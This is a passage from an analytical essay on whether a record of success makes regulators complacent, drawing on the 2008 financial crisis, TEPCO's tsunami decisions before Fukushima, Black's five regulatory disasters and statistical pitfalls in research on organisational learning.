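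Some of its findings suggest that officials in 2007 and 2008 were still judging risk by the calm years before the crisis. After Bear Stearns's hedge funds failed, Fed officials thought them "relatively unique", although many other funds had the same exposure. A month before Lehman collapsed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out how Lehman's derivatives would affect other firms. Geithner, who led the New York Fed, had warned of this kind of failure two years earlier.

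Four of the ten commissioners did not sign the majority's conclusions. In a joint dissent, three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, objected that the majority blamed too much on American regulation when banks had also failed in European countries with quite different rules.

The IMF did no better, although it had employed Rajan until the end of 2006. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues, 2011), a report by the fund's Independent Evaluation Office, examined its work from 2004 to 2007. The report found that the fund's main message had been overconfident about the soundness of large financial institutions, and that the fund had played down the risks of housing booms and financial innovation. It attributed these failures to groupthink, a general belief that a major crisis in the big rich economies was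 unlikely, and *intellectual capture*, meaning that staff were too impressed by the authorities and experts in those countries. The IMF did not regulate American banks and had little to gain from pleasing them, so lobbying by Wall Street is unlikely to explain its failure.

On 23 October 2008, Greenspan told a committee of Congress that he was in "shocked disbelief" that lenders had failed to protect their own shareholders (Andrews 2008, *Greenspan Concedes Error on Regulation*). He said he had found a flaw in his view of how markets work, and that it had shocked him because for 40 years or more he had had "very considerable evidence that it was working exceptionally well" (Lanman and Matthews 2008, *Greenspan Concedes to `Flaw' in His Market Ideology*). He conceded that he had been partly wrong to oppose the regulation of derivatives.

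In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan* (2008), Greenspan said that the data in firms' risk models had generally covered only the previous two decades, "a period of euphoria", and that capital requirements would have been much higher if the models had been fitted to periods of stress. He had warned in 2005 that such models could mislead.

### Success, ideology or industry influence?

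Greenspan's 40 years of evidence would have begun in the 1960s, long before the Great Moderation. He admired the novelist Ayn Rand, who championed unrestrained capitalism. Kohn traced the Greenspan doctrine to a 1997 speech on derivatives, and in 2000, after years of support from Greenspan, Congress passed a law that left most privately traded derivatives largely unregulated. The good performance of banks in 2001–02 came too late to have caused either the doctrine or the law. LTCM's near-collapse in 1998, which involved derivatives, should if anything have made both harder to defend, but officials seem to have counted this near miss as a success.

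The timing therefore suggests that ideology came first, and the record then made it harder to change. No crisis between 1987 and 2002 ruined the big banks, so Greenspan could count each one as support for his distrust of regulation. Success plays a smaller part in this account than in one where good years made watchful officials careless, but it still did harm. In 2005 Rajan was asking only for wider supervision and some rules on pay, and Kohn relied heavily on the previous four years to argue against him.

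Industry influence is also well documented. The commission reported that the financial sector spent heavily on lobbying and campaign donations, and that some firms could choose which agency supervised them. Asked about this in 2009, Rajan said there is always some regulatory capture, because officials come to see the world as the people they deal with do. He put more weight on ideology and on "hubris built up over decades of fairly strong growth and deregulation".

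The Fed's private discussions are a better test of capture than interviews, because officials who understood the danger might have admitted it there. In *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz studied transcripts from the Fed's interest-rate committee, which are published after about five years. They found that members generally interpreted worrying facts positively and treated anomalies as unimportant. The members relied on macroeconomics, which deals with totals such as output, inflation and employment. It gave them little help in connecting foreclosures to mortgage-backed securities, and those securities to the wider economy.

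This is strong evidence against deliberate concealment. It also resembles the competency trap, because the Fed had used macroeconomics to control inflation with great success, and the same tools were poor at tracing who owed what to whom. But the sociologists attribute the failure to the content of the framework, and their study did not compare the Fed with a central bank that used the same economics and had a worse record. The transcripts can't show whether a painful banking crisis in, say, 1998 would have made the committee look harder at the banks. The mortgage rules are also hard to explain this way. The Fed had the power to stop reckless lending and received complaints about it, so its failure to act looks more like a dislike of regulation than a failure to see the problem.

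Given the dissenters' point about Europe, American lobbying can't easily explain why regulators in other countries also let their banks take on too much risk. A run of good years across the rich countries could explain it, but so could shared economic ideas and international rules on bank capital. American mortgage securities also carried losses abroad, so the European failures were not fully independent of the American ones.

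### Does calm make crises more likely?

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued from the 1960s onward that stability is destabilising, because people borrow more when times are good. Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer (2018) tested this in *Learning from History*, using stock market volatility data from 60 countries, spanning up to 211 years. They split volatility into a slow-moving trend and departures from it. Long spells of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, but the level of volatility did not. The effect was largest after five years of calm, when a fall of 1 per cent below trend was associated with a rise of about 1 per cent in the probability of a crisis. Lending and borrowing also grew faster after calm periods, which is consistent with Minsky's argument.

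This is better evidence than any single case, because the sample includes calm periods that ended quietly as well as those that ended in a crash. It also reverses part of Kohn's argument, which treated low volatility as a sign of safety. But the study measured markets, not regulators. Calm may lead banks to borrow more even when supervisors stay alert, and supervisors may relax as well. The results don't show how much each contributes. Bhardwaj and Akkermans's confidence trap requires regulators to relax, while the evidence on volatility doesn't depend on their doing so.

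### Are regulators loosening capital rules again?

After 2008 governments made large banks hold much more capital. In November 2025 the three federal agencies that regulate American banks, including the Fed, eased one of these requirements for the biggest banks, with effect from 1 April 2026. The *enhanced supplementary leverage ratio* sets a minimum amount of capital in proportion to everything a bank holds, so a government bond counts as heavily as a risky loan. The agencies estimated that the change would cut required capital by about $13 billion, or less than 2 per cent, for whole banking groups and by more than $200 billion for the banks inside them, although other rules limit how much of the larger sum the groups can pay out to shareholders.

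In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the capital that British banks need, from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. It was the first reduction since the committee set the benchmark in 2015.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued for the American change. She said regulators had meant the leverage ratio as a backstop, but it had become the main limit on some big banks. It therefore discouraged them from safe, low-profit business such as trading government bonds, which the markets need most in a crisis. Her argument is about a flaw in the rule, so its strength doesn't depend on whether banks have failed recently. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, voted against the change, arguing that it would make a big bank's failure more likely and more expensive for the deposit insurance fund.

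The American record was not clean either. Silicon Valley Bank and two other sizeable banks failed in the spring of 2023, and that summer regulators proposed higher capital requirements, which they never adopted. The loosening followed a change of government in January 2025 and was part of a much wider programme of deregulation. Politics explains the timing of the loosening better than complacency does.

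The British decision is closer to the reasoning of 2005. The committee said that banks' assets had become less risky on average, that some banks mattered less to the system than before, and that regulators had become better at measuring risk. Greenspan had also relied on better risk measurement. But the Bank of England had tested banks against a hypothetical severe recession with large falls in house prices, instead of relying only on how they had coped with real recessions. Large banks in both countries still have far more capital than they had in 2007.

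## Did Japan's nuclear authorities before Fukushima believe their own record?

For decades Japan's government and power companies told the public that a severe accident at a Japanese nuclear plant could not happen. After 2011 people called this belief the *safety myth*. If officials believed it because they had gone so long without a severe accident, they made much the same mistake as the financial regulators. But they also had other reasons to say it, and some had seen evidence that it was false.

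### The accident

At 2:46 pm on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant were running, and they shut down automatically. A reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down, so it needs power for cooling. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, and its diesel generators took over. About 45 minutes later a tsunami swept over the site and stopped eleven of the twelve generators in service. This left five of the six reactors in a *station blackout*, with no alternating current from either the grid or the plant's own generators. The water also ruined most of the backup batteries and the pumps that carried heat to the sea. Over the next three days the three reactors that had been running lost their cooling one by one, and their fuel melted. The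 government ordered about 147,000 people to leave their homes.

### Who regulated whom

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inspected the plants and enforced the rules. It belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the guidelines that NISA applied and was supposed to check NISA's work. After a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel factory in Tokaimura in 1999, the government raised the commission's staff from 20 to 92, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency.

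Staff moved in both directions between the regulators and the industry. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) describes senior regulators taking jobs at power companies, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Industry engineers also went to work for the organisation that gave NISA its technical advice, because Japan had few independent experts. The companies lobbied together through the Federation of Electric Power Companies.

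### Planning for a short blackout

Under the Nuclear Safety Commission's 1990 design guide, operators had to be able to shut down and cool a reactor after a "short-term" loss of all alternating current. A senior executive told Acton and Hibbs that people took "short-term" to mean thirty minutes or less, so owners did not have to show that a plant could survive a longer loss.

In practice the plants did better than the guide required. The batteries at Fukushima Daiichi were designed to last eight hours, and those at unit 3 lasted about thirty. Some European experts thought the plant would probably have met the American standard of four to eight hours. The guide did harm because it didn't require anyone to consider what might disable the grid, the generators and the batteries together.

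Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed a commission to investigate the accident. According to *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), regulators told the power companies that they did not need to consider a station blackout, because the probability was small and other measures were in place. The regulators then asked the companies, which would save money by this decision, to write a report justifying it. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency did not answer several requests for evidence of this, and the commission had to use its legal powers to get it.

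They took a similar approach to severe accidents, those worse than a plant is designed to withstand. In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that operators should prepare for these voluntarily, using their own "technical competency" and "expertise". The operators planned for causes inside the plant, such as human error, and left out earthquakes and tsunamis. Some of the emergency equipment they installed was weaker than the normal equipment, so whatever broke the normal equipment would probably have broken the emergency equipment too. When regulators began to favour compulsory rules around 2010, the companies lobbied them to slow down.

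After the attacks of September 2001, the American regulator ordered plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool even if explosions or fire destroyed large parts of the site. Engineers call these measures B.5.b, after the clause in the order. The National Diet's commission thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed the measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. An American expert told Acton and Hibbs that the United States had encouraged Japan to do something similar. A Japanese executive said his industry had seen no direct link between protecting a plant from attack and keeping it safe, although losing the generators has much the same effect on a reactor whether a bomb or a wave destroys them.

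### The wave that TEPCO calculated

Each plant had a *design-basis tsunami*, the highest wave its owner had to show the plant could withstand. The table traces TEPCO's estimates for Fukushima Daiichi.

| Date | Estimate or warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | 3.1 metres, the height on this coast after an earthquake in Chile in 1960 | TEPCO put the seawater pumps 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings at 10 metres |
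| February 2002 | 5.7 metres, by a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | NISA neither reviewed the figure nor updated the licence |
| July 2002 | Government seismologists said a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima | TEPCO's tsunami engineers adopted this view around December 2007 |
| Spring 2008 | Up to 15.7 metres, based on the seismologists' view | On 31 July, TEPCO asked the civil engineers' society to study the question, and kept its existing estimate |
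| 7 March 2011 | TEPCO told NISA about the 2008 calculations | The tsunami came four days later |

On the day, the water reached 14 to 15 metres above sea level across much of the site.

Most of what is known about the 2008 decision came out in court from 2017 onwards. Okuyama reconstructs the decision from testimony and internal documents in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of a ten-year review of the accident. In 2006 the authorities revised their earthquake guidelines, mentioning tsunamis for the first time, and NISA asked companies to check existing plants against the new version. TEPCO's tsunami specialists, a small group of civil engineers, concluded that they had to use the seismologists' assessment. After seeing the 15.7-metre result, they began to study breakwaters and seawalls.

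Their managers did not accept the number. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the deputy head of the department, told prosecutors that he had felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with it and thought it unrealistic to build for such a wave, but admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department and later ran the plant during the accident, told the government's investigators that a possibility raised by academics was not enough reason to design for it. He also called himself "almost an amateur" in the subject. Sakae Muto, the second most senior executive in the nuclear division, made the decision on 31 July.

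Muto postponed the question but did not refuse to act on it. Makoto Takao, one of the tsunami engineers, testified that he "lost heart" at the meeting, and his manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". Their colleague Toshimichi Kaneto was confident that the study would confirm the danger and that TEPCO would build some defences a little later.

The delay then prevented other work. In July 2009 the tsunami engineers proposed a team of specialists from several departments. The manager of another group asked Sakai how they could expect busy equipment manufacturers to work on a wave of unknown height. Sakai had to agree, because Muto had left it to the civil engineers' society to determine the height.

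*The myth of absolute safety* (Benedict, 2014) reports that a seawall at Fukushima would have taken about four years to build. Work begun in the summer of 2008 would therefore have ended in 2012, probably too late for the 2011 tsunami. Waterproofing was much quicker. At the Tokai Daini plant, about 100 miles to the south, the Japan Atomic Power Company fitted waterproof doors and barriers between December 2008 and September 2009 for 33 million yen, a few hundred thousand dollars. It was also sealing the two pits that held the plant's seawater pumps, but had finished only one when the tsunami struck. The unfinished pit flooded, and the plant lost one of its three generators. The finished pit stayed dry, and the other two generators kept running.

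TEPCO's civil engineers knew about seawalls but little about reactors, and its reactor engineers did not see tsunamis as their job. Waterproofing was on a list of possible measures for a February 2008 meeting with TEPCO's president, but nobody carried it out at Fukushima Daiichi.

### How unlikely did TEPCO think it was?

In 2002 TEPCO published an estimate that the containment of unit 1, the shell that holds in radioactive material, would fail about once in 100 million years, counting only accidents that began inside the plant. By the end of 2010, according to a court judgment that Okuyama cites, TEPCO's engineers may have known that the chance of a wave above 10 metres was only slightly less than 1 in 10,000 a year. Such a wave was almost certain to wreck the power supply and damage the reactor core. The danger was therefore thousands of times greater than TEPCO's published estimate, and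 about ten times greater than the regulator's rough target of one containment failure in 100,000 years.

These odds can still seem small to a manager, because a 1 in 10,000 annual risk adds up to 0.4 per cent over a forty-year working life. But a company with many reactors takes that risk at each site, and according to Acton and Hibbs, IAEA guidance called for protection against earthquakes and tsunamis that occur once in 10,000 years.

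### Where the record entered the reasoning

Trust in the electricity grid is the clearest case of people reasoning from a good record. An executive told Acton and Hibbs that "we fundamentally believed" power would return within about half an hour. Japan's grid was very reliable, so this was a sound inference about ordinary faults. But experience with short power cuts was a poor basis for predicting the effects of an earthquake that brings down every power line to a plant and causes a tsunami.

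The lack of a meltdown also reassured people. Benedict says the few Japanese accidents had been so much milder than Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 that many people inside and outside the industry thought Japanese plants were very safe. The record was weak evidence for that belief. Japan had run the equivalent of roughly 50 reactors for thirty years, or 1,500 reactor-years. By the rule of three, that many reactor-years without a major release of radiation are consistent with a rate as high as one every ten years across the country. Acton and Hibbs put the world average, counting Fukushima, at one major release in about 7,500 reactor-years. A country with that average rate would have an 82 per cent chance of no major release in 1,500 reactor-years. Reactors on the same coast also aren't independent trials, since one wave can reach them all.

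The record also looked cleaner than it was. In 2002 TEPCO's top managers resigned after it emerged that staff had been falsifying reports to regulators for more than a decade. In one case they faked the results of a leak test on a reactor containment at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO conceded in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) that it had blamed these scandals on poor communication and had missed the decline in its safety culture.

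TEPCO based its first tsunami estimate on a single tsunami in 1960, and the plant's builders assumed that the area had little seismic activity because it had never suffered earthquake damage. The National Diet's commission found that Japan's nuclear rules in 2011 still assumed that natural disasters would not exceed precedent. The plant's forty years without a flood, from 1971 to 2011, could rule out only floods that came more often than about once every 13 years. A tsunami with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year would have a 96 per cent chance of not occurring in that time.

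Longer records were available. In the decade before the accident, researchers found sediment layers showing that huge tsunamis had flooded the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869. Acton and Hibbs cite a list of twelve tsunamis of more than 10 metres in and around Japan since 1498. By this measure the wave was a familiar danger for Japan but a novel risk for NISA and TEPCO, whose rules and experience covered much smaller waves.

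### Good at earthquakes

On 16 July 2007 an earthquake stronger than the design allowed for struck Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, and the operators shut down the running reactors safely. Some evidence suggests that people took this apparent near miss for a success. TEPCO decided to produce an extra interim report on two Fukushima reactors to show the public early that its plants were safe. According to the National Diet's commission, the earthquake should have made it obvious that a natural disaster and a nuclear accident could happen together, but NISA went on treating this as improbable.

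But in the testimony Okuyama quotes, no manager gives Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's survival as a reason for putting off the tsunami work. The clearer effect of the 2007 earthquake was that it kept them busy. The tsunami engineers worked within the centre TEPCO had set up for the recovery.

This fits the competency trap better than complacency. Japanese engineers were very good at protecting buildings from earthquakes, and the authorities kept putting effort into that skill. Much of NISA's research money went to earthquake safety, while no tsunami expert helped draft the tsunami clause in the 2006 guidelines. Acton and Hibbs say that designers put the emergency generators and batteries low in the buildings to protect them from shaking. Benedict says that the American design placed the generators underground to protect them from tornadoes. In both accounts, a precaution against another danger left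 the equipment more exposed to flooding.

### Why Onagawa survived

The Onagawa plant, about 75 miles north of Fukushima Daiichi, faced a tsunami of similar height and shut down safely. Its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, had moved the site to higher ground before construction because a staff civil engineer who knew the local history of tsunamis insisted on it. The plant stood nearly 15 metres above the sea, and the wave reached about 13. Onagawa was also lucky that the earthquake left one of its five power lines working.

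Tohoku Electric had the same regulators as TEPCO, belonged to the same lobby and told the public the same things about nuclear safety, so national culture and a weak regulator can't fully explain what happened at Fukushima Daiichi. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the National Diet's commission, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to obedience, groupism and a reluctance to question authority. Okuyama rejects this as a leap of logic, because many large organisations outside Japan have the same faults and many Japanese companies do not.

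The comparison is less informative about past success, because Tohoku Electric chose its site before the plant had any operating record to be complacent about. Its engineer drew on a record of disasters, and an official at the company's regulator might have done the same. One Japanese official suggested to Acton and Hibbs that top managers at Tohoku Electric listened because local staff took part in the decision, whereas TEPCO made such decisions at its Tokyo headquarters.

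### A promise to the neighbours

The safety myth is older than Japan's nuclear record. Japan began planning for nuclear power in the mid-1950s, when people remembered Hiroshima and Nagasaki and an American bomb test had just poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. More than 30 million people signed a petition against nuclear weapons. According to Benedict, supporters of nuclear power promised complete safety to win acceptance, and villages losing their young people also wanted the jobs and subsidies. No commercial reactor was running yet, so the promise can't have been based on experience.

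The promise was hard to qualify once made, because improving a plant implied that it had been unsafe before, and a realistic evacuation drill implied that people might have to evacuate. When TEPCO discussed its tsunami estimates in 2008, one manager worried that spoiling the scenery for the sake of safety might lead local people to question the plant. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission began to align its emergency guidelines with international standards, but it held back partly because it feared alarming residents who had so often heard that the plants were safe. Fewer than 15 per cent of the evacuees who answered the Diet commission's survey had ever taken part in a nuclear evacuation drill.

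The promise also gave TEPCO a legal reason to resist rules that it might otherwise have accepted. Opponents of nuclear power often sued, and the company feared that new rules would weaken its position in court by suggesting that the old ones were inadequate.

None of this shows that officials disbelieved what they said. Benedict, summarising an independent Japanese commission, argues that the companies and regulators came to believe their own myth. The best evidence for this is that Japanese power companies faced unlimited liability for nuclear accidents, unlike those in nearly all other countries. Acton and Hibbs report that the companies had apparently asked for this to show their confidence, which they would hardly have done if they expected a meltdown. But this is weak evidence of what TEPCO's managers believed in 2008, when they had a much higher tsunami estimate.

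### What the inquiries blamed

The National Diet's commission put the most weight on collusion. It called the relationship between NISA and the companies a typical case of regulatory capture, and overconfidence alone would not easily explain much of its evidence. The companies had improper influence over the method for estimating tsunamis, and NISA adopted it without checking its validity. TEPCO was due to finish its earthquake checks in June 2009 but postponed the deadline to January 2016 on its own authority, and NISA let it. Okuyama adds that on 3 March 2011, eight days before the accident, TEPCO staff met officials who were preparing a new government assessment of earthquakes and asked them to soften a passage about past tsunamis. By 8 March the officials had added a sentence saying that the data were insufficient.

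The cabinet had set up a separate inquiry in May 2011 (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, *Recommendations*, 2012). In its interim findings, the inquiry stressed that neither TEPCO nor the regulators had considered a tsunami beyond the design height, so there were no manuals, training or equipment for the loss of every power source. In its final report, it also criticised TEPCO for dividing work among departments that did not share information.

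The IAEA's main report on the accident, published in 2015, comes closest to blaming past success. In the foreword, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, wrote that people in Japan widely assumed the country's plants were so safe that an accident of this size was unthinkable. He said that operators accepted this assumption and that neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. But the assumption need not have come from a record of safety, since the promise of the 1950s would also have encouraged it.

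Acton and Hibbs compared Japanese practice with practice abroad. They blamed outdated methods, a regulator too close to government and industry, and an unwillingness to take advice from other fields. They thought perhaps the most important underlying cause was the belief that a severe accident was impossible. They were also the most careful about hindsight. Seismologists had expected an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 in the region, and almost none foresaw one of 9.0, so Acton and Hibbs said only that better methods "might" have predicted the scale of the disaster.

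*Lessons From Fukushima* compares four of the investigations and finds that each sponsor distrusted the others' inquiries. The investigations still identified mostly the same problems, although TEPCO's own report differed on some points. The sponsors' distrust makes this agreement stronger evidence, but all four investigations began after the disaster and were done with hindsight. The Diet's commission suspected that the earthquake damaged unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. TEPCO denied this, and the dispute remains unresolved because the reactor was too radioactive to inspect.

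### How much is left for past success to explain?

Past success explains the blackout rule better than it explains the other decisions. An industry whose power lines often failed for hours could not have convinced itself that planning for a half-hour blackout was enough. But the regulators let the companies write the justification, so the companies could use the record to argue for a rule they already had a financial reason to want.

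Belief in the record explains less about the voluntary rules for severe accidents and the neglect of B.5.b, where the fear of lawsuits and costly changes to old plants mattered more. Kurokawa suggested that a different kind of success, Japan's rapid economic growth, had led the people in charge of nuclear power to lose interest in anything "not invented here", including the lessons of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. This is plausible but hard to test.

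The safety record had the least influence on the 2008 decision. TEPCO's managers had a warning, staff who could study it, and practical reasons to wait. The record may have made a 15.7-metre wave seem absurd to men who had never seen one, much as the students who learned by pressing buttons gave too little weight to rare losses. Yamashita's "discomfort" with the figure fits this explanation, but the cost of building a seawall could also have caused it.

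Even if a clean record convinces nobody that the plants are safe, it can still do harm, because reformers have no accident to point to. The Diet's commission found that Japan had revised its nuclear laws only piecemeal, in response to actual accidents. The emergency law, for example, followed the Tokaimura accident. Within weeks of the March 2011 disaster, NISA ordered seawalls at least 15 metres high, although nobody had scientifically assessed each site. If a smaller tsunami had flooded a Japanese plant in about 2000, the authorities would very probably have strengthened the others, despite industry lobbying.

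In December 1999 a storm flooded part of France's Blayais nuclear plant, near Bordeaux, and cut some of its power. The French regulator made all nineteen of the country's nuclear stations reassess their flood defences, which took seven years and cost 110 million euros. Belgium later drew on the French flood when it reviewed its own plants. Japanese experts also knew about the flood but did not rigorously re-examine their defences. Institutions can learn from other countries' near misses, and the lack of an accident at home does not excuse Japan's authorities for failing to do so.

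### After 2011

In September 2012 the government replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent body under the environment ministry. Its staff are not allowed to return to the ministries that promote nuclear power. New standards followed in 2013, and existing plants had to meet them before restarting.

The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), an independent group, reviewed the reforms after ten years and was worried about how they were working. Suzuki, in *Creating the "shape of this country"*, argued that a "new safety myth" was forming. In his account, the regulator sets the power companies "homework", the companies complete it, and everyone concludes that the plants are safe. Companies then have little reason to look for dangers the regulator has missed. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO had 42 fire engines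 in two parking areas. An executive called this "extremely irrational" but said the company went along with the regulator because it didn't cost much. American companies had instead set up two national depots, each able to send pumps and generators to any plant in the country within 24 hours.

Suzuki wanted the regulator to talk more with the companies, as Japan's financial regulator does. Shunichi Tanaka, the authority's first chairman, disagreed. He insisted on open discussions because he thought private talks would make the public suspicious. Tanaka had good reason to be cautious after what happened with the blackout rule. But the objection to "homework" still applies, because public meetings don't make anyone search for risks that the rules leave out.

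Japanese courts have mostly cleared the people involved. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, finding that they could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro final in March 2025, after the third defendant had died. In June 2025, in a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Diet's commission had called the causes of the accident foreseeable, but it was judging institutions, and a criminal court needs proof against individuals. Suzuki worried that companies would conclude from such judgments that they need not prepare for anything the rules leave out.

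Nine reactors had restarted by the ten-year review, and Onagawa's unit 2 restarted in 2024. In January 2026 TEPCO restarted its first reactor since the accident, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant the regulator had kept shut for more than two years over security lapses. That month Chubu Electric, which had built a tall seawall at its Hamaoka plant after 2011, admitted that its staff might have selected data to make the plant's earthquake risk look smaller. The regulator, which had received a tip-off, halted its review of the plant. In 2009 its predecessor, NISA, knew that TEPCO's earthquake checks were incomplete but let Fukushima Daiichi keep running.

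## Does success usually make organisations worse, or are these hand-picked cases?

The 2008 crisis and the Fukushima accident drew attention because they were disasters. Nobody writes an inquiry report about an agency that grew careless after some good years but avoided disaster, or about one that stayed alert. Case studies can therefore show how success does harm, but not how often it does so.

### What inquiries leave out

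Suppose 1,000 agencies have each gone ten years without a disaster, and 400 of them have relaxed their checks. Suppose also that relaxing checks doesn't affect the risk, and every agency has a 2 per cent chance of a disaster over the next decade. About 20 will have one, including about 8 that had relaxed their checks. The inquiries into those 8 disasters will report that a good record led to complacency, and each will have documents showing that the agency cut its checks.

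If relaxing tripled the risk, 24 of the relaxed agencies and 12 of the others would have a disaster. Inquiries would then find complacency in two-thirds of disasters instead of two-fifths. But we couldn't tell from the two-thirds figure that relaxing raised the risk unless we also knew that only 40 per cent of all the agencies had relaxed, and nobody investigates the hundreds that relaxed and had no disaster.

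Hindsight creates the same problem inside a single organisation. Suppose a company's engineers write fifty memos a year about different dangers. After an accident, investigators find the one that described it, and it looks like a plain warning that managers ignored. To judge the managers fairly, we would need to know how convincing the other forty-nine memos were and what it would have cost to act on them all. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in experiments since the 1970s. This objection applies less to TEPCO, whose own tsunami engineers had accepted the warning, than to companies whose critics were outsiders.

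### How often does complacency appear?

Black picked her five regulatory disasters because nobody disputed that they were disasters and an independent body had investigated each one at length. So they can't show how often success does harm, but they do show what investigators find besides harm from success.

She sorted the causes into six groups: incentives, the workings of organisations and the system around them, weak regulatory methods, misunderstandings of the problem, poor communication, and problems of trust and accountability. Complacency after a good record is not one of the six, although some of the cases involve something like it.

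| Disaster | Nearest thing to complacency | Some of the other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky new houses in New Zealand, from the mid-1990s | None | Builders' declining skills, pressure to keep building cheap |
| Buncefield explosion, 2005 | Inspectors concentrated on known defects instead of reviewing all the safeguards | Two regulators that barely cooperated, an effect that experts did not understand |
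| Collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), 2008 | Supervisors trusted the bank too much and thought a collapse remote | Politicians' wish to protect London as a financial centre |
| Deepwater Horizon blowout, 2010 | BP paid too little attention to rare, severe accidents | Blocked safety rules, a regulator that also collected oil royalties |
| Pike River mine explosion, 2010 | None | Pressure to produce coal, too few inspectors |

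RBS comes closest to the confidence trap. From mid-2006 Britain's Financial Services Authority offered a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision to firms that seemed to have good controls and dealt openly with it. RBS received the dividend in 2006–07, and in 2008 the government had to rescue it with £46 billion. But the bank and its supervisors had often quarrelled, so years of good behaviour can't explain the trust. The regulator's report on the failure suggested that supervisors may have used the dividend partly to stretch limited resources.

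Something like complacency appears in three of the five cases, always beside other causes, and Black doesn't trace any of it to a good record. But her groups follow the parts of a regulatory system, so some of them could include the effects of a good record. The Pike River inquiry, for example, complained that a new law had removed special mining rules written in response to past tragedies. A country with more recent mining disasters might have kept them. But New Zealand was also moving from detailed rules to general goals in the building industry, which suggests a wider fashion in regulation.

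### Rocket launches

To find out how often success does harm, researchers need records of both successful and failed organisations. Rocket launches provide both, because failures are common and hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) compared what launch organisations learned from their successes and failures.

*Making the Most of Failure*, published by strategy+business, summarises a study of more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail than those that had not. After a year, organisations still had 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates hold from year to year, after five years they would still have more than half of what they had learned from failures and less than 1 per cent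 of what they had learned from successes.

Madsen and Desai found that organisations learned little from success, but they did not find that success made organisations worse. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that they also accepted that organisations might learn from success in other settings. The strategy+business summary goes further than the data when it suggests that successful organisations may grow complacent. Still, if failures teach more than successes, an organisation with a clean record knows less than it would have known after a few failures. That supports the claim for familiar dangers but provides little evidence about novel ones.

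Launch engineers are less impressed with how their industry learns. An article in The Space Review describes how engineers inspected the wiring on existing boosters, then developed new tools and procedures to protect it, but the same problem returned twelve years later. The article calls this kind of forgetting "a recurring nightmare". One launch in eleven fails, so the industry has had far more chances to learn than any port or nuclear regulator.

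### How chance can look like learning

The most serious objection to this research is that its usual method finds learning even where there is none. Researchers count an organisation's successes and failures so far, then look for the formula that best predicts the next result from the two counts. Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested this method on random data in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*.

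Suppose a surgeon does twelve operations and every fourth one fails. The surgeon is no better at the end than at the beginning.

| Operations | Successes before each one | Failures before each one | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | Three successes, then a failure |
| 5 to 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | Three successes, then a failure |
| 9 to 12 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2 | Three successes, then a failure |

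The straight-line formula that fits these results best is

chance of failure = −0.2 + 0.3 × earlier successes − 0.9 × earlier failures

Taken literally, each success makes the next operation 30 percentage points more likely to fail, and each failure makes the next one 90 points less likely to. The surgeon seems to grow careless after successes and learn a lot from failures.

The error comes from the way the counts work. Each failure raises the failure count and starts a new row of the table, so every row ends in a failure. Within a row, the failure always comes after the largest number of successes, which makes successes look dangerous. But the surgeon's risk is not actually rising, so to fit the later rows the formula has to treat each failure as lowering the risk.

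The failures are evenly spaced only to keep the arithmetic simple. If they came at operations 4, 6 and 12 instead, the best formula would still add 18 points for each success and subtract 51 for each failure.

Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 sets of 1,000 random results, each result with a 1 per cent chance of failure. A sound test would find a statistically significant effect in about 5 per cent of the sets by luck. They put the actual figure at close to half in one passage and above 99 per cent in another, both far too high. Part of the reason is a second fault in the method. Running totals keep growing instead of settling around an average, so the usual thresholds for significance don't apply to them.

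This matters here because the false pattern is the one we would expect if success made organisations worse. Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's work among the studies that count successes and failures in this way. They did not reanalyse the launch data, and they say that variations in method may reduce the error in some studies. For example, Madsen and Desai gave older experience less weight in their counts, which might help. Until somebody checks, their result is weaker evidence than its large sample suggests.

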